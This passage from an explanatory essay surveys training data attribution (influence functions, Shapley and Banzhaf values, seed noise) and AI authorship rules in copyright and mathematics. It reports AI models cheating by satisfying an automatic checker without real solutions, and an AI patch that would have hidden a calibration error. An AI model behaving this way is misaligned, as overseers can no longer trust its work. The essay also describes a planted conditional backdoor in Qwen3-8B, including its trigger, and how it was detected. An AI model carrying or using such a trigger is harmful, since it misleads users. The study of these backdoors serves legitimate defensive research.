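The same experiments also separate inaccurate estimates from randomness in training. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text by influence in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. Within a run, the scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, but rankings from different runs had correlations of at most 0.09. Most of this disagreement must therefore come from changes in the blocks' actual influence rather than errors in the formula.

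Retraining models instead of using a formula gives similar results. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers with and without each training example, starting from ten different sets of random parameters. They then calculated a p-value for each effect, the probability of seeing an average effect at least this large if the true average were zero. The mean p-value was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the typical effect was indistinguishable from noise. The mean for digits fell to 0.025 when all the runs started from the same parameters and only the order of the pictures varied.

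These training sets contained only 150 digits and 500 photographs. A single picture should matter more in a small set than in a large one, so the problem is probably worse for real models. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of training and test pictures with a consistent effect, however, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, compared three ways of valuing CIFAR-10 images across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between the rankings from different runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Under leave-one-out and the Shapley value, fewer than 10% of the images ranked in the top half in one run stayed there in all five. The paper also plotted the values of 20 images, five of which were mislabelled. Under the same two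 methods, the ranges of values for the mislabelled images largely overlapped with those for the correctly labelled ones.

### Why the Banzhaf value is steadier

The leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all averages of marginal contributions, and each marginal contribution is the difference between the scores of two trained models. Leave-one-out uses a single difference, so it has the full noise of two training runs. The Shapley value averages many differences but gives them unequal weights. With 20 examples, the other 19 can form groups of 0 to 19 examples, and each group size gets a weight of 5%. Only one group is empty and only one contains all 19, so a tenth of the value depends on two differences. The Banzhaf value weights all 524,288 differences equally, so their errors mostly cancel.

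The table illustrates this for 20 examples, assuming that the score of every possible group has independent noise of the same size. The *safety margin*, explained below, is Wang and Jia's measure of robustness.

| | Noise in the value, relative to one score | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave-one-out** | 1.4 | 1 |
| **Shapley value** | 0.10 | 13 |
| **Banzhaf value** | 0.002 | 512 |

The safety margin is the smallest total change in the scores that could reverse the order of two examples when one beats the other by an average of at least 1 unit at every group size. Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. That margin is large, but the total noise also grows with the number of groups. Twenty examples form about a million groups. If each group's score is off by 1 unit, the total change (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 1,000. So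 in the worst case, noise of about half a unit per score is enough to reverse the order under the Banzhaf value, and about a hundredth of a unit is enough under the Shapley value.

Nobody trains a model for every group. Instead, an analyst can sample groups at random and estimate an example's Banzhaf value by subtracting the average score of the sampled groups without it from the average score of those with it. The analyst can so reuse the same trained models for every example, which Wang and Jia show isn't possible for any other semivalue.

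The drawback of this steadiness is that the Banzhaf value measures what an example adds to only about half of the data, because nearly all groups in a large dataset contain about half of the examples. Leave-one-out measures what the example adds to all the other examples, so the two results can differ, as they do for the two copies of a web page.

A more stable ranking isn't necessarily more useful. Ranking pictures by file name would be perfectly stable, but it wouldn't show which pictures helped the model. Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets and used data values to find them. The Banzhaf value was the best method on six datasets, but the Shapley value beat it on four. On one of those four, a fraud dataset, the F1 score was 0.65 for the Shapley value and 0.47 for the Banzhaf value.

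### Influence on a distribution of models

Training on one dataset can produce many different models, depending on the random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats this randomness as part of what attribution should explain, and compares the distribution of models trained with an example to the distribution trained without it.

Suppose every training run that includes a certain document produces a model that assigns a 50% probability to the right answer to a question. Without the document, half of the runs produce models that assign it 10% and the other half 90%. The average is 50% either way, so the document has no influence on the average. But including it removes the variation between runs, which would matter to a company that can afford only one training run.

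This also happens with real training. In a simple curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. For handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would make the models more consistent, and retraining without those examples confirmed that it did.

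On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, so detecting the change takes many training runs. A method could predict that change well and still do badly when tested against a single retrained model.

The paper also gives a new justification for influence functions that doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. It starts from unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters to extra weight on example $k$ after $t$ steps, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If every step uses all the data, then

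$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta\,\bigl(H_t\,r_t+\nabla \ell_k(\theta_t)\bigr)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. The sensitivity stops changing when the expression in brackets is zero, which is the same equation as in the derivation above. Its solution is $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$, the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this also holds in the limit for training on random batches, even if the loss has many minima, and each run then has its own influence function at the minimum it reaches.

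Their proof requires neither a unique optimum nor an invertible Hessian. The curvature can be zero in some directions, which the formula then ignores, as long as it isn't arbitrarily small in the others. Training must still approach a minimum quickly enough, with steps that shrink at a suitable rate. If it ends at a *saddle point*, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, the sensitivity grows without limit. The example must also not push the model along the flat directions, where the curvature is zero. Even then, the sensitivity may include a part along those directions that depends on the history of the run, and the formula leaves this part out. It was negligible in their test, where a small network predicted the strength of concrete, and the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training. In the 86-million-parameter language model, by contrast,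 the sensitivity was still growing at every step.

### Certified ranges

Another response to instability is to report a range instead of a single number. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) gives each training example an interval for its score, calculated to hold for every dataset within a chosen distance of the real one. If the intervals of two examples don't overlap, their order is *certified*, meaning that no change to the data within that distance should reverse it.

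The scores come from TRAK, a method that compares the gradients of two examples and gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Small changes in those directions can therefore change the scores a lot. With the ordinary distance between datasets, the intervals were too wide to certify any pairs, but with a distance that counts movement in those directions as larger, they certified 68.7%.

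The scores are the same in both cases. The new distance certifies more pairs because it excludes the changes that would have disturbed the scores most. That may be reasonable if such changes are unlikely in practice, but the 68.7% figure measures robustness only to the changes the new distance allows. The experiment also trained only the 5,130 parameters in the last layer of an image classifier, and the intervals don't cover variation between random seeds.

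The same work produced a method for finding mislabeled data that doesn't need exact shares. The width of an example's interval depends on its *self-influence*, a measure of how unusual the example is compared with the rest of the data. The researchers gave 5,000 of 50,000 pictures a wrong label, and checking the 20% of pictures with the highest self-influence found 94% of the errors.

### Participants who inflate their own credit

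Hospitals that can't share patient records can still train a model together. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can also estimate how much each hospital contributed and divide a payment accordingly.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, simulated ten participants jointly training image classifiers. The participant with the lowest credit added a small amount of artificial data to its own training, designed to look valuable to the server. In one setting, its share of the credit rose from 5% to 17% and its rank from tenth to second. In the other eight settings, its rank rose to between fourth and seventh. A standard filter for suspicious updates almost never caught the manipulation. The method also worked when the server used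 leave-one-out instead of a Shapley-based value.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a participant can gain extra credit this way without harming the model, but accuracy fell in six of their nine settings, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1. Where it rose, the participant may have earned some of the extra credit. A more precise calculation would not necessarily stop the manipulation, because the participant changes what the server measures rather than exploiting errors in the measurement.

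### What more computation can fix

Better algorithms and more computing power can reduce the errors from approximating the Hessian, from treating large changes as small and from numbers that grow too large. Enough repetition can also remove the noise from an average over seeds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the values from two single runs, the correlation between two averages of $R$ runs each is

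$$\frac{R\,\rho}{1+(R-1)\,\rho}$$

This formula assumes that the noise is independent and equally large for every example, so it is only a rough guide for rankings. For Wang and Jia's results, it suggests that reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take two runs for the Banzhaf value, about 230 for the Shapley value and about 9,000 for leave-one-out. The last figure is especially uncertain, because a correlation of 0.001 is hard to distinguish from zero. Each run is a complete valuation, which for the Banzhaf and Shapley values involves training many models.

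The average may still not be what the publisher wants to know. Suppose including the book lowers the surprisal of the test text by 3 nats in half of all runs and raises it by 1 nat in the other half. The average effect is a reduction of 1 nat, but no single run shows that effect. The company sells one model from one run, and the book may have made that model worse. More runs would measure the two possibilities more precisely, but they wouldn't determine whether to pay for the average effect or the effect in the model customers use.

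Someone could instead fix the seed and ask about that one run. The answer is then definite, but it also depends on how the company removes the book. It could leave a gap in the batches that contained the book, as Nguyen and colleagues did by giving the removed example a weight of zero, or move all the later text forward. In a long run, even that difference could lead training to a different minimum.

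Estimates are more stable for larger groups of examples. When Lee and colleagues compared runs, the rankings of individual blocks were unrelated, but worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The researchers then continued training the larger model without one kind of text at a time, using three seeds for each. Without the worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

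## Using data attribution to explain model behaviour

Lee and colleagues' model failed without worked arithmetic examples, which shows that it needed that kind of text. The failure doesn't show what fraction of the model's skill came from any one example, or how the model works out a sum.

An attribution score can help support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. People who use these scores to explain a model's behaviour easily confuse the claims with one another.

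| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **This example ranks high** | An accurate calculation under a stated definition of influence |
| **Removing this group changes the behaviour** | Retraining without the group, and without other groups of the same size for comparison |
| **This example accounts for x% of the behaviour** | Retraining results, plus a baseline and a rule for dividing interactions |
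| **This is how the model computes its answer** | Experiments on the model's internal activity while it answers |

A training example's high rank is only weak evidence that removing it would change the model's behaviour. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, points out that an example can resemble a behaviour without having contributed to it. To test whether the highest-ranked examples contributed, researchers need to remove them, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes.

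Retraining compares the answers of two finished models, so it reveals little about what happens inside either. To show that a model answers by detecting a certain word, researchers would have to alter the internal signals that represent the word and check that the answer changes as predicted.

### Planted faults in Qwen3-8B

Li and colleagues define influence by a behaviour, an intervention and a training process. They tested how much the choice of behaviour matters in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation and an answer, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. In one corrupted example, the explanation correctly puts the length of a car key at about 2 inches, but the answer is 2 feet. In another, the question is which of four words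 is unlike the others, and the answer is right, but the explanation is that water is wet.

They then used four attribution methods and four measures of behaviour to try to find each kind of fault. The detection score is 1 if all the faulty examples rank above all the others, and about 0.1 for a random ranking, because each fault affects a tenth of the examples.

The best measure depended on the fault. For wrong answers, measures based only on the answer letter scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13, hardly better than chance. For mismatched explanations, a method that compares gradients scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation, but only 0.24 with the answer's lead over the next-best letter. Anyone asking which examples made the model's responses worse therefore has to specify which part of the response they mean.

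Li and colleagues also planted a *conditional backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In 500 training examples, they paired a wrong answer with a question that had the heading "Review Set" and a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. Another 500 examples had the same kind of note under the heading "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions with both the Review heading and the note. When only one was present, it answered correctly about 94% of the time.

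One of the methods used to find the planted examples was TracIn, which compares the gradients of a training example and a test question at several points during training and adds up the results. TracIn's detection score was 0.481 when the behaviour was defined as the loss on the whole response, but 0.872 when it was defined as the logit of the planted answer, with the same model and training data. The same change raised the score from 0.246 to 0.855 on Google's Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.115 to 0.464 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, simply comparing the model's internal representations did better, at 0.626.

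A detection score measures only how well the method ranks the examples. To test the examples' effect on the model, Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B without the 10% that TracIn ranked highest. The model then gave the planted answer about 5% of the time, down from 80.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. Removing a random 10% instead left the rate at 80.9%. This is good evidence that removing the top-ranked group changes the behaviour.

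### Why the drop can't be divided into percentages

It doesn't follow that the top 10% accounts for nearly all of the behaviour and that each example in it accounts for a small part. The other removal tests show why. Each row below except the first describes the removal of 500 examples, with results averaged over three runs.

| Examples removed | Fraction of the planted examples removed | Rate of the planted answer after retraining |
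|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 80.9% |
| **Random** | 11% | 80.9% |
| **Top 500 by gradient similarity (answer logit)** | 22% | 79.5% |
| **Top 500 by TracIn (answer's lead)** | 75% | 5.1% |
| **Top 500 by TracIn (answer logit)** | 84% | 5.3% |
| **All the planted examples** | 100% | 5.0% |

The planted examples together raise the rate by about 76 percentage points. If each contributed equally, removing 75% of them would have left the rate at about 24%, and removing 22% would have lowered it to about 64%. Instead, the rate fell to the minimum in one case and barely moved in the other.

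So adding roughly a quarter of the planted examples makes almost no difference, whether or not the rest are present. Yet four such quarters together produce the entire effect. Because the examples are more or less interchangeable, the Shapley value would give each about 1/500 of the credit, but no experiment on a single example would show 1/500 of the effect.

The results in between are erratic. TracIn with the loss on the whole response removed about half of the planted examples, and the rate afterwards averaged 56% but varied enormously between runs. This variation would make sense if a run needs some minimum number of planted examples to learn the behaviour. The result for a method called LESS is harder to explain. It removed only 11% of the planted examples, no more than chance, but the rate still fell to an average of 62%, again with a wide spread.

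The experiment also does not show how the model carries out the behaviour. The model might check for the word "Review", or for the absence of the word "Practice". Every test question had one heading or the other, so both rules would produce the same answers. Removing the planted examples would also eliminate either rule.

### Finding the evidence and finding what matters

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on several practical tasks. Its retraining tests suggest that the training examples that most affect a factual answer are not always the ones that state the fact.

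In one test, researchers trained models on ten supporting sentences for each of 285 facts, mixed with 5,000 irrelevant sentences. For the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, put 87% of the supporting sentences in its top 50. LESS, which uses gradients, found only 4%. But removing the top ten examples and retraining had a larger effect when LESS chose them, leaving the model with 29% of the test facts right, compared with 39% when BM25 chose them. The same was true of two smaller models.

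The difference between 29% and 39% is informative, but the overall fall is harder to interpret. The test used only facts that the original model had got right in all five attempts, so the model would probably have got some of them wrong after any retraining. The published results include no comparison with removing random examples.

In another test, they planted false facts in the training data, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada" in some sentences. In one altered sentence, the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada, and after training the model answered that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada. Attribution did find examples that caused the planted answers in this test. They removed each method's top ten examples for each altered name and retrained. On test questions where the 8-billion-parameter model had always given the planted answer, the rate of planted answers fell to 1% with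 gradient similarity and 27% with BM25.

The results were less convincing for unsafe behaviour. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing internal representations found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.99. But after they removed the 30 examples this method ranked highest and retrained the model, the rate of fully unsafe answers on one set of test prompts rose from 60% to 74%. On another set, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS lowered the rate from 41% to 23%, although a model trained on no unsafe examples had a rate of 32%. Removing some of the unsafe examples is unlikely to work better than removing all, so much of the variation is probably noise.

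No attribution method was best at everything, and simpler tools often did as well or better. Choosing training pages with a classifier that rates how educational each web page is gave slightly better models than choosing them by gradient similarity, and took about a tenth of the computation.

### Scoring groups instead of single examples

The top ten examples in a ranking may not be the best ten to remove or keep, even if every score is right, because they may largely repeat each other. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* therefore scores groups directly. A group's score is how much uncertainty about the model's answer increases, in nats, when the group is missing from the training data. The paper also uses an easier-to-compute version, which measures how much the group would reduce uncertainty if it were the only training data.

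To illustrate this second version, suppose an answer is the sum of two unknown quantities, with variances of 0.64 and 0.36. Example A is a noisy measurement of the first quantity and reduces its variance to a fifth. Example B does the same for the second. Repeating measurement A with the same amount of noise would reduce the first variance to a ninth of its original value. For normally distributed quantities, the information gained is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the total variance falls.

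| Training data | Remaining variance | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| **B** | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| **A and a repeat of A** | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| **A and B** | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the examples are scored separately, A and its repeat rank highest, and their scores add up to 0.72. As a pair, however, they are worth only 0.42, while A and B together are worth 0.80, more than the sum of their separate scores. The paper's method picks one example at a time and recalculates the value of the others after each choice, so it would pick A and then B.

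The paper tested its group scores by removing the selected examples, retraining the model, and checking whether it now failed test cases it had previously got right. On two image datasets, the group scores did at least as well as every other method. On a text task, an influence function did better when the groups were small.

A second test trained a model on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, selected in different ways. Its accuracy was 35.3% with examples chosen for the information they provided as a group, 30.8% with random examples, 23.2% with those ranked highest by an influence function, and 15.7% with those ranked highest by TRAK. The last two methods did badly partly because they chose too many pictures from a few categories. Forcing them to choose equally from every category helped a lot, but they still did worse than the group method.

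The calculation does not divide the extra 0.27 nats that A and B gain together into a share for each, just as Heo and colleagues' method does not divide its terms for pairs.

### Tracing behaviour to pretraining text

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. Repeating it to check an attribution is too expensive for most studies of large models.

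*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) is a typical case. The study looked for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, the study searched an open collection of similar text instead. It therefore cannot establish that the models saw these documents or that the documents produced the features. The paper describes its attribution as correlational and says that training models with such documents added or removed was beyond its budget.

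This problem is widespread, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check that the highest-scoring examples had properties relevant to the behaviour. In one of those studies, Ruis and colleagues examined models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the fact in question was among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases.

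Researchers have done thorough retraining checks on much smaller models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* studied how models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, learn 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, the researchers set aside sentences that directly contain it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy on the pattern always fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing the sentences for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

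The checks involved training 270 models, and the study still includes a warning that its scores may not predict the size of a removal's effect. So this evidence supports a claim about removing a group, but not a percentage for each sentence.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without all the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, then checked whether attribution identified the removed sentences. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed group, compared with at most 35% for facts.

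A data attribution method ranked the sentences in a model's Wikipedia training data for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Of the highest-ranked sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two places and 19% mentioned both. The model may really learn from sentences that mention only one of the places, or the method may rank them too high. Retraining without those sentences could settle this, but the experiment removed only sentences chosen in advance.

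### Hypotheses and explanations

Imperfect attribution can still be useful, because nobody can test millions of sentences one by one and researchers need some way to choose candidates. A list of candidates can contain many mistakes and still be far better than guessing, as long as someone tests it. The researchers in the grammar study began without a theory of which sentences would matter. One sentence they found, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", supports a preference for "themselves" in much more complicated sentences. When they grouped the patterns by the influential sentences they shared, they recovered three of the five categories that linguists had already sorted them into.

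*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) goes further and argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution. It accepts that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the ones to train it on next, but thinks that finding out why they were influential can help developers choose better. It also says that attribution should be judged by whether it improves those choices at equal cost, a stricter test than whether it produces a plausible story.

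Readers can easily find a plausible story in almost any list of influential documents. In the Wikipedia model, 22% of the highest-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments rank high because their method rescales every example's gradient to the same size, which gives a single mention of a place more weight in a very short text. A reader who saw only the list could instead conclude that models learn geography from newspaper datelines.

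Similarity of style can mislead in the same way. When Jiao and colleagues added polite refusals of harmful requests to the training data, attribution methods flagged many of the refusals as causes of unsafe behaviour. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average detection score of LESS, one of these methods, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while the score of a classifier built to recognise unsafe text fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

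*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that a method which matches retraining more closely may not be better at finding the source of a fact, because retraining is partly random. The paper's tests use invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them, so the ranking can be checked directly. Nobody has a list of correct sources for the behaviour of a large model trained on the web. Without retraining such a model, researchers can say only that certain documents rank high under their method.

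### Information supplied with the question

The influence of something a person types is much easier to test, because one can delete it and run the model again in seconds. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did the Model Use That?* to find out whether models can correctly report which information changed their answers.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney". If the model answers "Sydney", Zhou and colleagues ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They call the suggestion *influential* if the model answers "Sydney" at most once, and *non-influential* if it does so at least three times. They leave out cases where it does so twice. A suggestion that the model doesn't adopt also counts as non-influential.

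Of the eleven leading models tested, nine acknowledged the suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so 71% and 55% of the time, but they also credited the suggestion in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

The training method, CREDIT, first has a model answer questions and end each answer with a line stating what it relied on. Software then reruns each question without the supplied information and corrects only that line, and the model trains on the corrected answers. The main measure averages a model's accuracy on cases where the supplied information influenced the answer and its accuracy on cases where it did not, so a model that always gives the same statement scores 0.50. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same answers with the correct lines shuffled between them gave 0.50, so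 the improvement did not come from learning the format.

The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because a trivial rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A more informative test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the trivial rule can score no better than 0.50. On this test, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

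A model doesn't automatically apply what it learns about one kind of information to others. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its score for information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. CREDIT's full training, on four kinds of information, raised that score to 0.84 but barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds before the user's message.

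The location of the acknowledgement also matters. Another version of the training taught the model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning, which users don't see. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the final answer stayed at 0.50.

Even a correct statement doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues stress that their definition covers only whether the answer changes, and that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. They also don't claim that the model observes its own workings. It might, for instance, have learned to recognise the kinds of question it can answer without help.

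The statements are yes-or-no judgements about each piece of information, and they don't divide the answer into shares. The test works for a suggestion because deleting it leaves the question in place, but deleting the question would leave nothing to answer.

Redundant information causes the same problem here as with the two copies of a web page. If a user and a search tool both supply the right answer and the model needs only one of them, then under this definition the model relied on neither.

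## Assigning authorship without percentages

Copyright offices, courts and journals regularly decide who the author of a work is without calculating anyone's share. They usually ask whether a person did something specific, such as choosing the words or taking responsibility for the result. Several people may meet such a condition, or nobody may, because there are no shares that have to add up to 1.

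Dividing money, unlike assigning authorship, requires a formula, and people can agree on one even when there is no true share for it to measure.

### Human control in US copyright law

US law recognises only humans as authors. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture as the work of a program called the Creativity Machine. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The court pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for humans, since copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow or widower. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Mills reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that courts in several countries have similarly ruled that only a person can be an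 inventor on a patent.

Thaler named no human author. Most people who use AI do contribute something, but it may not be enough to make them authors. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a human must have sufficient control over the *expressive elements* of the material, such as the particular words of a story or the shapes and colours of a picture, as opposed to the idea behind it. The Office decides case by case whether the control was sufficient.

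The test applies to parts of a work as well as to the whole. In 2023 the Office registered a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The registration covers the human-written text and the human's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, applicants must disclose it and briefly describe what the human author contributed, but they don't have to give a percentage.

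The 2025 report concluded that a prompt alone doesn't provide enough control with the technology then generally available. A prompt tells the system what the user wants, but the system settles most of the details. The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists a hand and the clothes beneath the robe among the details that the prompt didn't control. The Office also held that revising a prompt many times doesn't help, because the Supreme Court has ruled that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright.

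### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging this rule in court over a picture that won an art award at a state fair. In 2022 he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, getting four pictures each time. He chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it, then applied to register the whole picture in his own name without mentioning AI.

In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office treats Allen's 624 attempts as evidence against him. The Office argues that Midjourney doesn't follow prompts as direct instructions, so users may have to try hundreds of times before they get a picture they like. Most of what appears in the picture depends on Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from.

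The Office relies on earlier cases about people who commissioned work from others. A woman who told programmers what her company needed was not an author of the program they wrote, and a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch was not an author of the finished floor plan. But a man who assembled several maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them could be an author, because the printer only had to carry out his instructions. The dispute is therefore partly about whether Midjourney was more like the draughtsman or the printer.

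Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The argument has some merit, since a photographer doesn't choose every detail either and may take hundreds of pictures to get a good one. But moving a camera to the left has a fairly predictable effect on the picture, while adding a word to a prompt in 2022 often did not. Newer tools that let people change one part of a picture and keep the rest could weaken this objection. The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to current technology, so people may gain copyright in more of what they make with AI even if the law stays the same.

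The Office offered to register Allen's own changes to the picture if he gave up the claim to what Midjourney had produced. It refused registration because he declined, not because his share of the picture was too small. Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial. Law360's listing of the case shows no ruling, and its latest entry, from January 2026, covers the Office's request.

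Deciding whether Allen had enough control takes less information than deciding what percentage he contributed, but it is still a judgement, and two people with almost the same amount of control could get opposite decisions.

### Credit and responsibility in mathematics

Mathematicians care more about who found a proof than about who chose its wording, so they need a different rule. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference of about 60 people, reserves credit for humans and holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the proofs and for citing earlier work. They should disclose the tools they used and try to find the sources behind a result, since AI systems often fail to credit them. If they can't, they should say so in the paper.

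The declaration pairs credit with responsibility. The two usually go together in ordinary mathematics, but they did not in the 3SUM paper. Alman and Vassilevska Williams took full responsibility for the proof but say they did not discover its central algorithm, so crediting them with the discovery would contradict their own account. Following the declaration's reminder that AI does not replace the human labour behind a result, some of that credit would go to people like Coppersmith and Schönhage. That seems fair, although neither of them found this algorithm.

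King would instead give an AI system substantive credit if a discovery probably would not have happened without it. King keeps this credit separate from legal responsibility and accepts that the test needs detailed records. Claude would pass the test for the 3SUM proof. The Anthropic employee and the older mathematics would pass too, but that doesn't matter because the test only gives a yes or no.

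However, if two AI systems independently found the same proof on the same day, neither would pass the test, as with Holmes and Watson. The test also depends on what would have replaced the system. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist supervising an AI agent that wrote scientific software, has the same problem with its rule that credit should reflect how irreplaceable a contribution was. The agent did most of the work, measured by time. The physicist redesigned the program's structure, rejected a patch that would have hidden a calibration error, and identified the correct formula. No agent in the study could have made these three decisions, but a later agent might be able to, and the physicist would then seem to deserve less credit for the same work.

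King and the declaration disagree less than they appear to. A paper can state that Claude discovered an algorithm, as the 3SUM paper does, and still list only people as authors. The statement about Claude records a historical fact that helps readers judge what AI can do, and the author list shows who will take responsibility for mistakes.

### Describing roles

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, conclude that information theory papers don't need to report a percentage split between humans and machines, and that the split would be extremely difficult to calculate. Measuring contributions by time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance could give different percentages. The contributions may also depend on each other, as when a human simplifies a problem, an AI proves a lemma about the simpler version, and a human uses the lemma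 to finish the proof.

They recommend describing what people and AI did at each of four stages, and they define categories for each stage. For the 3SUM proof, the result would look roughly like this:

| Stage | What happened | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| **Formulating the problem** | An employee set a task in cryptography and the model changed direction | AI-refined |
| **Finding the solution** | The model worked through a long session without human input | Agentic workflow |
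| **Checking the proof** | An AI model certified the main results in Lean | Formal verification |
| **Explaining it** | Two researchers simplified and rewrote the argument with Claude's help | Human-led |

This is much more informative than "60% the model" because it would let another researcher see which parts of the process to copy and which to distrust. Tian and Narayanan also ask authors to name important components that came from AI. Even a short lemma may need prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle.

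Even so, the categories involve some judgement. 3SUM was a famous problem long before the session, so one could argue that humans formulated it. The table also doesn't determine who deserves more credit, a question Tian and Narayanan deliberately leave out of their scheme.

For *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems and built software for AI systems to work on them. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21. The researchers consider 10 of these genuine, while at least four involved cheating, such as satisfying the automatic checker without explaining anything. The write-ups were poor and will take people a lot of work to understand.

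They distinguish three kinds of contribution to this project:

- choosing the problems, building the software and running the models
- training the models
- understanding the solutions, writing them up and explaining them to others

They want mathematicians to give increasing weight to choosing problems and explaining solutions. They argue that mathematics aims at human understanding, and that solving problems may become a less important part of human research as AI improves. This is a reasonable view about what to reward, but they stand to benefit from it because choosing the problems is their own contribution. It also leaves open how much weight each kind of work should get.

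Scientific journals already have a system called CRediT for recording who did each task, such as writing or software development. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes adding a scale for how much AI did at each stage and how independently it worked. AI systems would still not be authors. If many journals adopted this, researchers could check, for example, whether papers with more AI-written software have fewer human co-authors.

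### A survey of 155 workers

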